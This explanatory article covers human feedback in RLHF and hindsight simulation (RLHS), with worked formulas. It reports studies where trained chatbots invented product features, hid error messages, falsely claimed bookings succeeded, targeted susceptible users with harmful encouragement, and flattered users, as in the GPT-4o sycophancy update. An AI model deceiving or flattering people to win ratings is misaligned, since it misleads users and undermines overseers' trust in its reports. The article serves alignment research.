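# Human feedback on realized outcomes versus feedback on anticipated outcomes

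## What is the difference between feedback on anticipated and on realized outcomes?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare or score the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get better predicted judgments. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the method with the success of ChatGPT. Developers now combine RLHF with training in which the model imitates written examples and training that rewards answers a program can check.

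Most human feedback is on anticipated outcomes. A person judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the judgment rests partly on a guess about what the answer will lead to. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton call this "human prejudgement". Feedback on a realized outcome comes from someone who has seen what happened after a person followed the answer. The two kinds of feedback often agree, but when they differ, models trained on them learn to meet different standards. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed a method between the two, in which a model generates plausible consequences and raters see them before judging. The contrast is older than computing. The American philosopher John Dewey held that valuations are predictions which people test by acting on them.

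### How judgments become a training signal

Collecting preference data starts with a set of prompts, the questions and requests that users type. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that later work copied. The team started from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that continued whatever text it received, and turned it into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Most of their prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model. The team used a screening test to pick about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt they saw. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, and each pair records which of two answers the contractor preferred. The contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

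Other teams ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though they often reduce the reply to A or B before training. Lambert points out that the preferred answer may be incorrect, because when both answers are wrong, the rater picks the less wrong one. Professional raters still supply much of the data, but language models increasingly replace human raters. The leading companies have not made public how they mix the two.

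A reward model turns these pairs into a score for any answer, including answers that no rater has seen. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and replacing its last layer, so that it outputs a single number instead of a next word. They fit it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A ≻ B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x, A) is the score that the reward model gives to answer A. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater who sees both answers to x will prefer A. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, which keeps every term positive. Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(r(x, A)) gives an equivalent form:

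P(A ≻ B | x) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))]

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the formula to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. It compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

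To fit the scores, developers compute a penalty for each pair in the data, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. They then adjust the reward model to make the average penalty as small as possible. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.13 when A's score was two points higher than B's and 2.13 when it was two points lower. The fitted scores rank the responses in the order that best reproduces the raters' choices, but the fit is never perfect. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained predicted about 72% of the choices made by contractors whose data was used in training, and about 70% of those made by other contractors.

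The last step is to train the language model. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the language model in small steps toward answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which uses no separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

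The formula has no term for when the rater judged or what the rater knew. It applies equally well whether the rater has only read the two answers or has also seen their results, so any difference between foresight and hindsight has to come from the data. Liang and colleagues used both PPO and DPO with both kinds of judgment.

### What the rater knows

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture format, and asks a shop's chatbot which of three sets to buy. Only the chatbot has the full specifications, so the shopper has to rely on what it says. After the conversation, the shopper buys one of the sets or leaves without buying. Liang and colleagues used cases like this in their main experiments. Each set has a price and eight other features, and the listing may leave some features unspecified.

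If the shopper rates the conversation as soon as it ends, the rating is anticipated-outcome feedback, which some authors call immediate or foresight feedback. At that point the shopper knows whether the chatbot was polite, answered the question and made a recommendation that sounded right. But the shopper still has only the chatbot's word that the recommended TV has 8K resolution.

Realized-outcome feedback comes after the shopper has bought the television, taken it home and switched it on, and can see its resolution. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a real deployment in which users rated a language model's answers on the spot and again after acting on them. Users often revised their first ratings, especially of how accurate and relevant the answer had been. Accuracy is also the quality that the television shopper is least able to judge from the conversation alone.

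In simulated-outcome feedback, a model generates the shopper's decision and its result, for instance that the TV turned out to be 4K, and the rater sees both before judging the conversation. This requires no real purchase, and the rater no longer has to forecast the consequence, but the accuracy of the simulated consequence depends on the model.

Hindsight of either kind covers only what the user chose. A shopper who buys the first television finds out only about that one, and a shopper who buys nothing may find out nothing at all. In a study with human participants by Liang and colleagues, the experimenters told buyers whether their purchase met the requirement, gave non-buyers no further information, and then asked everyone for a second rating. The study is a borderline case between simulated and realized outcomes. The buyers learned a true fact about the product listing, but they were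 playing shoppers with assigned requirements and did not have to keep and use the television.

"Outcome" has another meaning in this field, which is easy to confuse with anticipated or realized outcomes. An outcome reward model, as Lambert explains it, predicts whether a solution, typically to a math problem, will end in the correct answer. That outcome is part of the text, and nobody has acted on it yet. A correct answer to the wrong question would still count as a success.

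### Who judges, and how long afterwards

The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor might misread what the user had wanted. A hired rater also can't easily learn how things turned out, because the consequences happen to someone else. The team at first asked contractors to mark answers that were "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They asked instead about narrower properties, such as whether an answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Contractors could judge most of these from the text alone, but one, whether the answer "gives harmful advice", still seems to require the kind of forecast the team was trying to avoid.

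Many products let users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, and OpenAI added these presses as a training signal for a ChatGPT update in April 2025. Users know what they wanted and will still be there when the consequences arrive. But a user who presses the button on reading an answer is predicting how it will turn out, just as a contractor is when ranking answers. In a statement about the update, reproduced in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model had become insincerely supportive. Lambert also mentions an open question, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, about whether people should rate answers to their own prompts, since they may favor answers that flatter their views.

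Waiting longer does not by itself give the rater more knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) lists several signals that a chatbot company could train on, including a thumbs-up, the mood of the user's next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. The paper uses heart-shaped reactions, partly because they were common enough to train on and correlated with longer-term measures such as whether users stayed. A return visit comes a day later than a heart, but it shows only that the user came back. A user who bought a television on the chatbot's advice may still be waiting for it to be delivered. A programmer who runs a suggested piece of code, however, can see a realized outcome within seconds. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its assistant Composer on live use, where most interactions are still short. A rating given after a month can still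 be a guess, so the length of the delay and what the rater knows need to be described separately.

### From clips to text

Early work on learning from preferences required much less foresight from raters. Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot moving or a program playing an Atari video game. The contractors were told to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. For example, they were to prefer a clip in which the program's ship shot an enemy to one in which the ship was hit. A typical comparison took three to five seconds. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour by raters who could see whether the robot landed upright.

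The raters judged behavior that had already happened, but only in very short clips. They couldn't see what followed each clip, so their judgments still involved some anticipation. In the racing game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress toward passing another car, before the program had passed it. The program learned more than one trained on the game's own score, which rarely received a reward because it rarely passed a car by chance. Feedback on anticipated outcomes can therefore help when raters can tell what leads to what, because it gives the learner guidance that the final result would provide too rarely.

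When researchers applied the method to language models, they kept the comparisons and the Bradley-Terry formula, but people now compared written answers instead of clips of robots. A clip shows an action and its immediate effect, whereas a chatbot's answer is only the action, and its effect depends on what the reader does next. In the training set-up of Ouyang and colleagues, the model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends before any reader acts on the answer. In the 2026 edition of his book, Lambert still describes comparing finished answers as the common way to collect preferences.

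### Where the difference is small and where it is large

The difference nearly disappears with a joke, because a joke has its effect when it is read, and a rater who laughs has observed the outcome. Much the same is true of a bedtime story or a limerick. Requests of this sort were common in the early data. Contractors labeled about 46% of the prompts from InstructGPT's customers as requests to generate text. That category is only a rough guide, because a cover letter is also generated text, but the outcome its writer wants is an interview. The value of a text also depends on how it is used. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a toxic passage, which may do harm when a chatbot sends it to a customer but may be useful to someone training a filter to detect toxic passages.

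Mathematics and programming fall somewhere in the middle. A program can check a final answer or run a test immediately, and developers now train models directly on the results of these checks, without asking for anyone's preference. But passing a test today doesn't show whether a colleague will be able to maintain the code next year.

The difference is large when users ask for advice. Liang and colleagues, who ran experiments on shopping, restaurants and online courses, argue that in many settings the value of an answer lies in its real-world consequences, which come about through the user's decisions. Someone who asks which course to take may need weeks to find out whether the recommendation was sound. With advice about health or a change of job, it may take years, and by then other causes will also have affected the result.

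In all these cases, the user has to act before the answer can do any good, and cannot check the answer before acting. Both conditions matter. If a card in front of the shopper listed each television's resolution, the chatbot would immediately lose its good rating for a false claim about resolution, and a rating given at home a month later would reveal little more about that claim.

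## Why can rating answers before their consequences reward misleading ones?

A shopper who rates the chatbot before using the television is partly rating how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot's answer is one of the main influences on that expectation. Training that favors highly rated answers therefore favors answers that raise expectations, whether or not the television meets them.

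Liang and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone optimizes it. Shoppers' satisfaction may be a fair guide to the quality of advice until a model is trained to raise it. The model can then raise it by giving better advice or by making the same advice sound better. Liang and colleagues call the typical result of the second approach "positive illusion", in which the model invents or exaggerates good features and omits or downplays bad ones. In their experiments, satisfaction ratings rose during training while true utility, a score for how well the shoppers' choices met their requirements, fell.

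### What the answer can change

Liang and colleagues define the rater's forecast formally and call it the foresight value. For a finite number of possible states of the world, and without the time subscripts, the definition reads:

V(z; θ) = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z; θ), summed over all states s

Here θ is what the person wants, such as an 8K television. A state of the world, s, includes the facts about the televisions, and z is the person's state of mind when the conversation ends. The term b(s | z) is the probability that a person in state of mind z assigns to s, and EU(s, z; θ) is the utility the person would get on average from then on if the world were in state s. The foresight value is the average of these utilities, weighted by the person's beliefs.

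The chatbot can change the person's state of mind, z, and through it the belief b. It cannot change a television's resolution, and the definition treats the person's wants as fixed. z also appears inside EU because it affects what the person does next, such as whether they buy. Liang and colleagues accept that influence, since advice is supposed to affect decisions, but they object when the conversation also distorts the forecast of what a given decision will lead to. Truthful answers work through the belief too. A shopper who learns that a set has 8K resolution rightly becomes more optimistic about buying it, but a false claim raises the foresight value just as much if the shopper believes it.

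### The television example in numbers

Liang and colleagues score a shopper's utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a TV set that fails the shopper's requirement. A set that meets it scores the price of the cheapest suitable set divided by the price paid, so the best deal scores 1. Suppose that none of the three sets has the 8K resolution that the shopper requires. The shopper leaves if the chatbot honestly says so, but buys a set if the chatbot falsely presents it as the cheapest with 8K.

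| Answer | Shopper's decision | Utility expected after the conversation | Utility after seeing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None has 8K" | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| "This one has 8K" | Buys it | +1 | −1 |

For their theoretical analysis, Liang and colleagues assume a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry formula with one extra number, the inverse temperature β:

P(false ≻ honest) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β × (U(false) − U(honest)))]

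The formula multiplies the gap between the two utilities by β. A rater with a high β nearly always picks the option with the higher utility, and a rater with a β near zero picks almost at random. This example uses β = 2, chosen only for illustration. Before the outcome, the gap is 1 − 0 = 1, and the rater prefers the false answer with probability 1 / [1 + exp(−2)], or about 0.88. After the outcome, the gap is −1 − 0 = −1, and the probability falls to 1 / [1 + exp(2)], or about 0.12.

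In 100 such comparisons, about 88 early judgments would favor the false answer, compared with about 12 late ones, even though the raters want the same thing throughout. A reward model that fitted the early judgments perfectly would score the false answer two points above the honest one, and training would make false answers more common. This can happen even if the raters are careful and the model has no plan to deceive them.

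The 0.88 figure assumes that the shopper fully believes the claim. A shopper who thinks it is true with probability p expects a utility from buying of p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1), or 2p − 1. If p is 0.75, the expected utility is 0.5 and the shopper prefers the false answer with probability 0.73. If p is below one half, the shopper buys nothing and expects 0, the same as after the honest answer. On these assumptions, the false answer has an advantage when the shopper thinks the claim is probably true, and is otherwise rated no worse than the honest one. The example ignores that real shoppers may well mark down a claim that sounds suspicious, and that people make errors in forecasting their own feelings, such as how much they will enjoy a sharper picture.

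The incentive to mislead also depends on the facts, and is strongest when the truth is disappointing. If one of the sets does have 8K resolution, an honest recommendation of it already leads the shopper to expect a utility of 1, and a lie can't raise that expectation.

### Hidden actions and unknown futures

Raters can also go wrong because they cannot see what a system has already done. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem mathematically. In its example, an assistant tries to install software for a user. Two attempts produce an error, but in one the assistant redirects the error message so that the user never sees it. The user prefers that attempt because it seems to have gone better.

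Lang and colleagues consider cases in which what happened fully determines what the rater sees. They prove that if the system RLHF would favor falls short of the best possible system, it shows "deceptive inflation", "overjustification" or both. In deceptive inflation, the system's work appears better than it is. In overjustification, the system sacrifices some real performance to make a good impression, for example by cluttering its output with long logs.

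Showing raters more of a system's work can expose a hidden error, because the error has already happened and a complete log would reveal it. But even with a complete log, a student judging today whether an online course will be worth the weeks it takes still has to predict how it will turn out.

The television example involves both problems to some degree, because the television's resolution is already fixed when the shopper rates the conversation. Liang and colleagues allow for such mixtures and argue that RLHF goes wrong wherever raters are very uncertain about the present or the future. Their analysis differs more clearly from that of Lang and colleagues in how it treats the answer. Lang and colleagues assume that what people observe depends on the state of the world and not directly on the system's actions. They set aside cases such as an AI system that manages a client's savings and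 assures the client that they are growing. In the shop, however, the chatbot's assurance is the shopper's main evidence.

Lang and colleagues also consider a rater who knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly about the consequences. This rater's judgments would be right on average, because they would discount any claim that the system makes regardless of the facts. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it suggests that experienced and skeptical raters would weaken the incentive to mislead. However, raters have little time to learn how a model behaves when it changes with every round of training.

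### Hurried raters and simulated users

The first experiments outside shopping date from 2024 and used small models that are now well out of date. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. Their models answered questions about long passages and wrote computer programs. Thirty-five people hired online judged whether the answers about passages were correct, with three minutes for each answer and the passage in front of them. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

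After RLHF, raters' approval rose by 6 or 9 percentage points for the passages, depending on the reward model, and by 14 points for the programs, but the share of correct answers barely changed. Raters also accepted wrong answers more often. For the passages, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one of the reward models, and for the programs it rose by 18.3 points. The trained models backed wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and they wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests raters tended to run.

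The passage contained the correct answer, so these raters lacked time rather than knowledge of the future. The study is relevant to foresight only by analogy, because in both cases the rating depends on a guess that the answer itself can influence.

The result has also not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training set-up. The reward models scored answers without seeing the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. The language model saw so little of the passage that in about 86–88% of cases it could not have worked out the correct answer. When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with a newer model and gave both the language model and the reward model the full passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward hacking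 (getting a high training score by means the designers did not want) disappeared.

In a further run, they used the newer model but left the text out again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet reward hacking did not return, so the missing text alone cannot explain the original result. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human ratings. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt how much this incentive affects models trained through ordinary RLHF with hired raters, which they distinguish from training on users' reactions.

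In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, a therapist chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rated such encouragement well. When only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to identify them from cues in their background information and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

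The booking error is a hidden action of the kind that Lang and colleagues analyzed. The therapy case is closer to a failure of foresight. Williams and colleagues list this among the causes of bad feedback, since users may approve an answer whose harm appears only later. Later ratings can also reward misleading answers if users have seen only some of the consequences. In a third setting, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the later part of the conversation after they had acted. Those who tried it gave higher ratings because they had seen only a pleasant first experience and not the harm, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks.

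Williams and colleagues call this third set-up unrealistic and designed much of the simulated feedback to be exploitable. They argue only that a small minority of real users plausibly rates this way. Evidence from real users has since appeared.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of the April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, recognized the problem by Sunday and began to restore the earlier version on Monday.

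Before the release, OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. These users liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, because it relied heavily on the kind of immediate judgment that had probably helped to cause the problem. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests was specifically for sycophancy.

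The thumbs signal was only one of several changes. Others involved the model's memory of past conversations and the use of fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The company did not publish a comparison in which only the thumbs signal differed, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributed. The company was also monitoring user feedback, among other things, over the weekend when it discovered the problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it promised to revise its methods to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

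### How people rate flattering advice

Flattery can please someone at once without giving them a false forecast, and a good rating for it may accurately reflect that pleasure. It becomes misleading advice when it changes what people expect from their actions, as when a chatbot assures someone who has hurt a friend that there is no need to apologize.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in total, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and to repair it.

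The participants nevertheless rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher on average than that of answers without the flattery, according to the paper's 2025 preprint. The difference was the same for imagined situations and for live conversations with a model. Participants also had more confidence in the sycophantic model's competence and integrity. A company that trained on these ratings would reward advice that made people less inclined to make up after a quarrel. But the experiments measured what people were willing to do, not how their quarrels ended, so they don't show whether anyone would have lowered the rating later.

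### Ratings in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to that question by studying conversations between users and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They had a language model look for signs of "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user would come away with false beliefs or hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Examples include the chatbot confirming a user's delusion of being under surveillance, declaring a user's partner to be a narcissist, or writing a message to an ex-partner for the user to send word for word.

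Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of false beliefs in only 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Relationship advice is also hard for users to check before they act on it.

To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern held for all three kinds of risk and was similar across subjects.

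When the conversation showed that the harm had occurred, ratings fell below average for some kinds of harm but not all. Some users had sent a message that Claude had drafted and came back to say they regretted it, typically with remarks like "it wasn't me". Conversations with such harmful actions received far fewer thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had taken on moral judgments at odds with their own values. But where users had adopted false beliefs, the share of thumbs-up stayed above average. Some of these users had ended relationships or canceled subscriptions because of these beliefs, and most of them went on believing. They were living with the consequences but did not see them as the result of bad advice.

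Hindsight probably explains part of the low ratings. However, the classifier identified harmful actions partly by expressions of regret, and a user who has just written "I regretted it instantly" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The category therefore selects for unhappy users to some extent. It also leaves out users who felt regret but never returned to the conversation. Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations rather than the same person's ratings before and after acting, and each thumbs press applied to a whole conversation. They could not know how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

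### Where an immediate rating is enough

Williams and colleagues point out that thumbs ratings cost the provider nothing. The provider can also keep training on them while people use the product. OpenAI still describes the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user who asked for a table and got an essay knows at once that the response missed the request, and would learn nothing more by waiting a month. Someone who never returns to the conversation won't give a later rating.

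An immediate judgment is enough when the rater can see everything that matters, as with a joke. In the corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues, a reward model trained on the preferences of people who compared answers on a public website scored each answer without any information about its consequences. Once the model was given the full passage, training on its scores raised accuracy by 23 percentage points. The same should hold for a translation when the rater reads both languages, or for a summary of a document the rater knows well. In these cases a company may gain more by giving raters better access to the facts, or more time, than by asking them again later.

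Developers combine immediate ratings with other signals, so the bias in those ratings need not carry over unchanged into the finished model. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, another name for a reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answer from larger and larger batches. If the preference model had scored disempowering answers higher, as users' thumbs ratings did, the share of such answers among its picks should have risen as the batches grew. The share hardly changed, so the preference model did not favor disempowering answers as users had, but it did not reliably penalize them either.

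## How does hindsight simulation work, and what has been proved about it?

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a rater compares two conversations after seeing a simulated outcome of each. Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes because exposing real people to the results of bad advice would be costly and hard to justify. Once the rater has chosen, training continues as in ordinary RLHF.

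### From two conversations to one preference

Each example in the shopping experiments begins with a made-up catalogue. A program picks one of ten kinds of product, such as televisions or dishwashers, and describes three options. Each option has eight features, and the description of each feature is favorable, unfavorable or missing. This allows 3^8, or 6,561, different descriptions for each kind of product, not counting prices. The chatbot sees the whole catalogue, while the shopper, who has one absolute requirement, sees at most the prices.

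Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B plays the shopper, and a smaller Meta model, Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B, is the chatbot being trained. The shopper visits two stores, asks each store's chatbot about the requirement, and then buys option A, B or C, or nothing. To make these decisions more reliable, Liang and colleagues have the shopper model write out its reasoning first, and then use the choice it gives the highest probability.

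Next, a world model generates what follows from each decision, for instance that the television arrives and has 4K resolution. The simulated shopper, who now knows how both visits ended, picks the store with the more satisfactory service. Liang and colleagues use comparisons because real customers tend to judge a service against earlier ones. Each comparison yields one preference pair. They collected 11,000 pairs for each chatbot and used 10,000 to train it with PPO or DPO and the rest for validation. To compare this method with RLHF, they also had the simulated shopper choose between the stores without seeing any outcomes.

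A language model acted as both user and rater, although the method also allows human raters. The outcomes were also simple. In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues wrote that the system provides "ground truth information about the outcome", whereas in the later version they described a world model that simulates it. Either way, the system mainly has to establish whether a product in a catalogue has a certain feature, which is much easier than predicting whether a student will benefit from an online course.

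### How much the rater finds out

Liang and colleagues tested two amounts of hindsight. With partial hindsight, the shopper learns about the product they bought, much as a real buyer would. With oracle hindsight, the shopper gets all the information, including facts about the options they passed over.

One of their failure cases shows what partial hindsight can miss. A shopper wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, and cost $950 and $770. Option C costs $584, but its listing doesn't mention the racks. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight called A the only suitable option. The shopper bought it and got adjustable racks, so the outcome gave no sign of a mistake. By the experimenters' formula for true utility, the purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81, where B would have scored 1. The shopper would have had to find out about B to mark the chatbot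 down for leaving it out.

When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with PPO, average true utility was 0.18 with partial hindsight and 0.24 with oracle hindsight. They infer from this small gap that the main problem is people's mistaken predictions of consequences rather than their limited view of the facts. But partial hindsight already reveals whether the product has the required feature, which affects the score most. Buying a product without it lowers the score by up to two points, from 1 to −1, while overpaying for a suitable one lowers it by a fraction of a point. The gap might be wider in a task where the rejected options mattered more.

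### Hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define the hindsight value as the sum of the rewards that a person has actually received. Counting steps from the end of the conversation, it is:

U = r(0) + γ × r(1) + γ² × r(2) + … + γ^N × r(N)

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, which measures how well that step serves what the person wants. N is how far ahead the rater can see. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. A rater who knows all the rewards in the sum does not need to forecast any of them.

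During training, none of this has happened yet, so RLHS raises an expected hindsight value:

H(z; θ) = Σ P(s | w) × EU(s, z; θ), summed over all states s

Here the weights, P(s | w), come from the world model, and w is the information available to it. The foresight value has the same form, but its weights, b(s | z), are the person's own beliefs after the conversation.

When the shopper in the television example believes the false claim about 8K and buys the set, the foresight value is +1. A world model with the catalogue in its prompt assigns zero probability to the set having 8K, so the expected hindsight value is −1.

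This reversal depends on the assistant's words affecting the predicted result only by changing what the person does. To meet this condition when the world model is a language model, Liang and colleagues propose leaving the conversation out of its prompt, so that it predicts the result from the catalogue and the purchase but not the chatbot's claim.

The chatbot's claim could still reach the world model through the shopper's explanation. The prompt that asked simulated shoppers for a decision also asked them to explain it, and their explanations repeat what the chatbot told them. One shopper bought a television "because it meets my absolute requirement of 8K resolution", although its listing gave no resolution. Passing that sentence to the world model along with the decision would break the condition, so the world model should receive only the decision.

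Leaving the conversation out also discards any true information in it. If the catalogue wrongly lists an 8K TV as 4K and the chatbot correctly says it is 8K, the simulation will penalize good advice. The world model therefore needs its own reliable source of facts. The catalogue is that source in the shop, but nothing comparable exists for someone considering a job change.

### What Lemma 1 and Theorem 1 prove

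Any simulation has to stop at some point, and both of the formal results concern the error from stopping. Lemma 1 compares two versions of the assistant. Let D be the true difference between the utilities that people get from them over an unlimited future, and let D_N be the difference when the count stops after step N. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, then:

|D_N − D| ≤ γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

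This follows because stopping after step N leaves out only the rewards from step N + 1 onward. At each of those steps, the rewards under the two assistants can differ by at most r_max − r_min, and discounting multiplies that difference by γ^(N+1), γ^(N+2), and so on. These factors add up to γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ).

With rewards from −1 to 1, the utilities of two assistants can differ by at most 2 / (1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.9 and 200 when γ = 0.99.

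| Last step counted (N) | Error bound, γ = 0.9 (largest difference 20) | Error bound, γ = 0.99 (largest difference 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 198 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 162 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 120 |

The bound is γ^(N+1) times the largest possible difference. Getting it below 1% of that difference takes 43 steps after the first when γ is 0.9, and 458 when γ is 0.99. People who ask about their health or career care a good deal about distant results, so simulations for them would have to run longest.

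Theorem 1 applies the same bound to a rater's choices. It assumes a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry formula with inverse temperature β, the number that sets how consistently the rater picks the better option. Let D now be the difference in utility between two particular courses of events, and let E be the error bound. The probability that the rater prefers the first course then lies between these two values:

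1 / [1 + exp(−β × (D − E))] and 1 / [1 + exp(−β × (D + E))]

As N grows, E shrinks toward zero, and the rater's choices approach those of someone who could see the entire future. If D = 1 and β = 2, that ideal rater would prefer the better course 88% of the time. With γ = 0.9 and N = 50, the theorem puts the actual rater's figure between 86% and 90%. With N = 20, the range is 8% to more than 99%, which is too wide to show which course the rater would usually prefer. These are worst-case bounds, and the shop is far from the worst case. One step of hindsight is enough there because everything that counts toward a shopper's utility is settled once the product arrives.

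Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case N = 0 and see the theorem as support for their finding that hindsight helps, but the match is only loose. In the lemma, stopping early means ignoring the rest of the future, whereas a shopper who rates the chatbot on the spot forecasts the rest, and the chatbot has influenced that forecast. The false claim about 8K raises the forecast, but it adds nothing to a sum that ends before the television arrives. The theorem establishes that judging by a longer stretch of consequences is more accurate than judging by a shorter one. The case against foresight comes instead from the definitions and from the condition that the predicted result of an action doesn't depend on what the assistant said.

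### When the world model is wrong

Neither result accounts for mistakes in the simulated outcomes. If a world model's estimate of an action's utility is off by up to ε, the estimated difference between two assistants can be wrong by up to 2ε, on top of the error from stopping early. Raising N does not reduce this added error and may well increase it, since each simulated step builds on the one before. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a model may miss causes and effects that unfold over several stages.

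In the abstract of the version published in 2026, Liang and colleagues stress that hindsight helps even if the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. They reason that the world model's errors don't depend on the assistant's answer, so the assistant has no incentive to manipulate them.

That is a good reply about the result of any given action. But the chatbot's answer still influences which action the user takes, and therefore which of the world model's errors affect the simulated utility. Suppose the world model has no catalogue and gives the recommended television a probability q of having 8K, whatever the chatbot said about it. The honest answer still leads to no purchase and earns 0, while the lie leads to a purchase with an average simulated utility of 2q − 1.

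With q = 0.3, the lie earns −0.4 on average, so training discourages it even though the world model has no access to the truth. With q = 0.6, the lie earns +0.2 and beats the honest answer. A rater with β = 2 who sees one simulated outcome per comparison would prefer the lie about 35% of the time in the first case and 58% in the second. Training rewards the chatbot for talking people into purchases when the simulator overestimates how well those purchases turn out, even though the chatbot has not manipulated the world model.

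A policy could therefore still learn to steer users toward choices that the simulator overrates, but the incentive is narrower than under RLHF. Once a shopper has decided to buy, further exaggeration doesn't improve the simulated outcome, though it would still raise the shopper's forecast. Developers can also reduce the problem by improving the simulator, for example by giving it the catalogue.

Theorem 1 also assumes that the rater judges what happened by fixed preferences. In RLHS, the rater considers the conversation as well as the outcome, so a charming chatbot might still get a better rating than a blunt one after equally bad purchases.

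### How well language models simulate users

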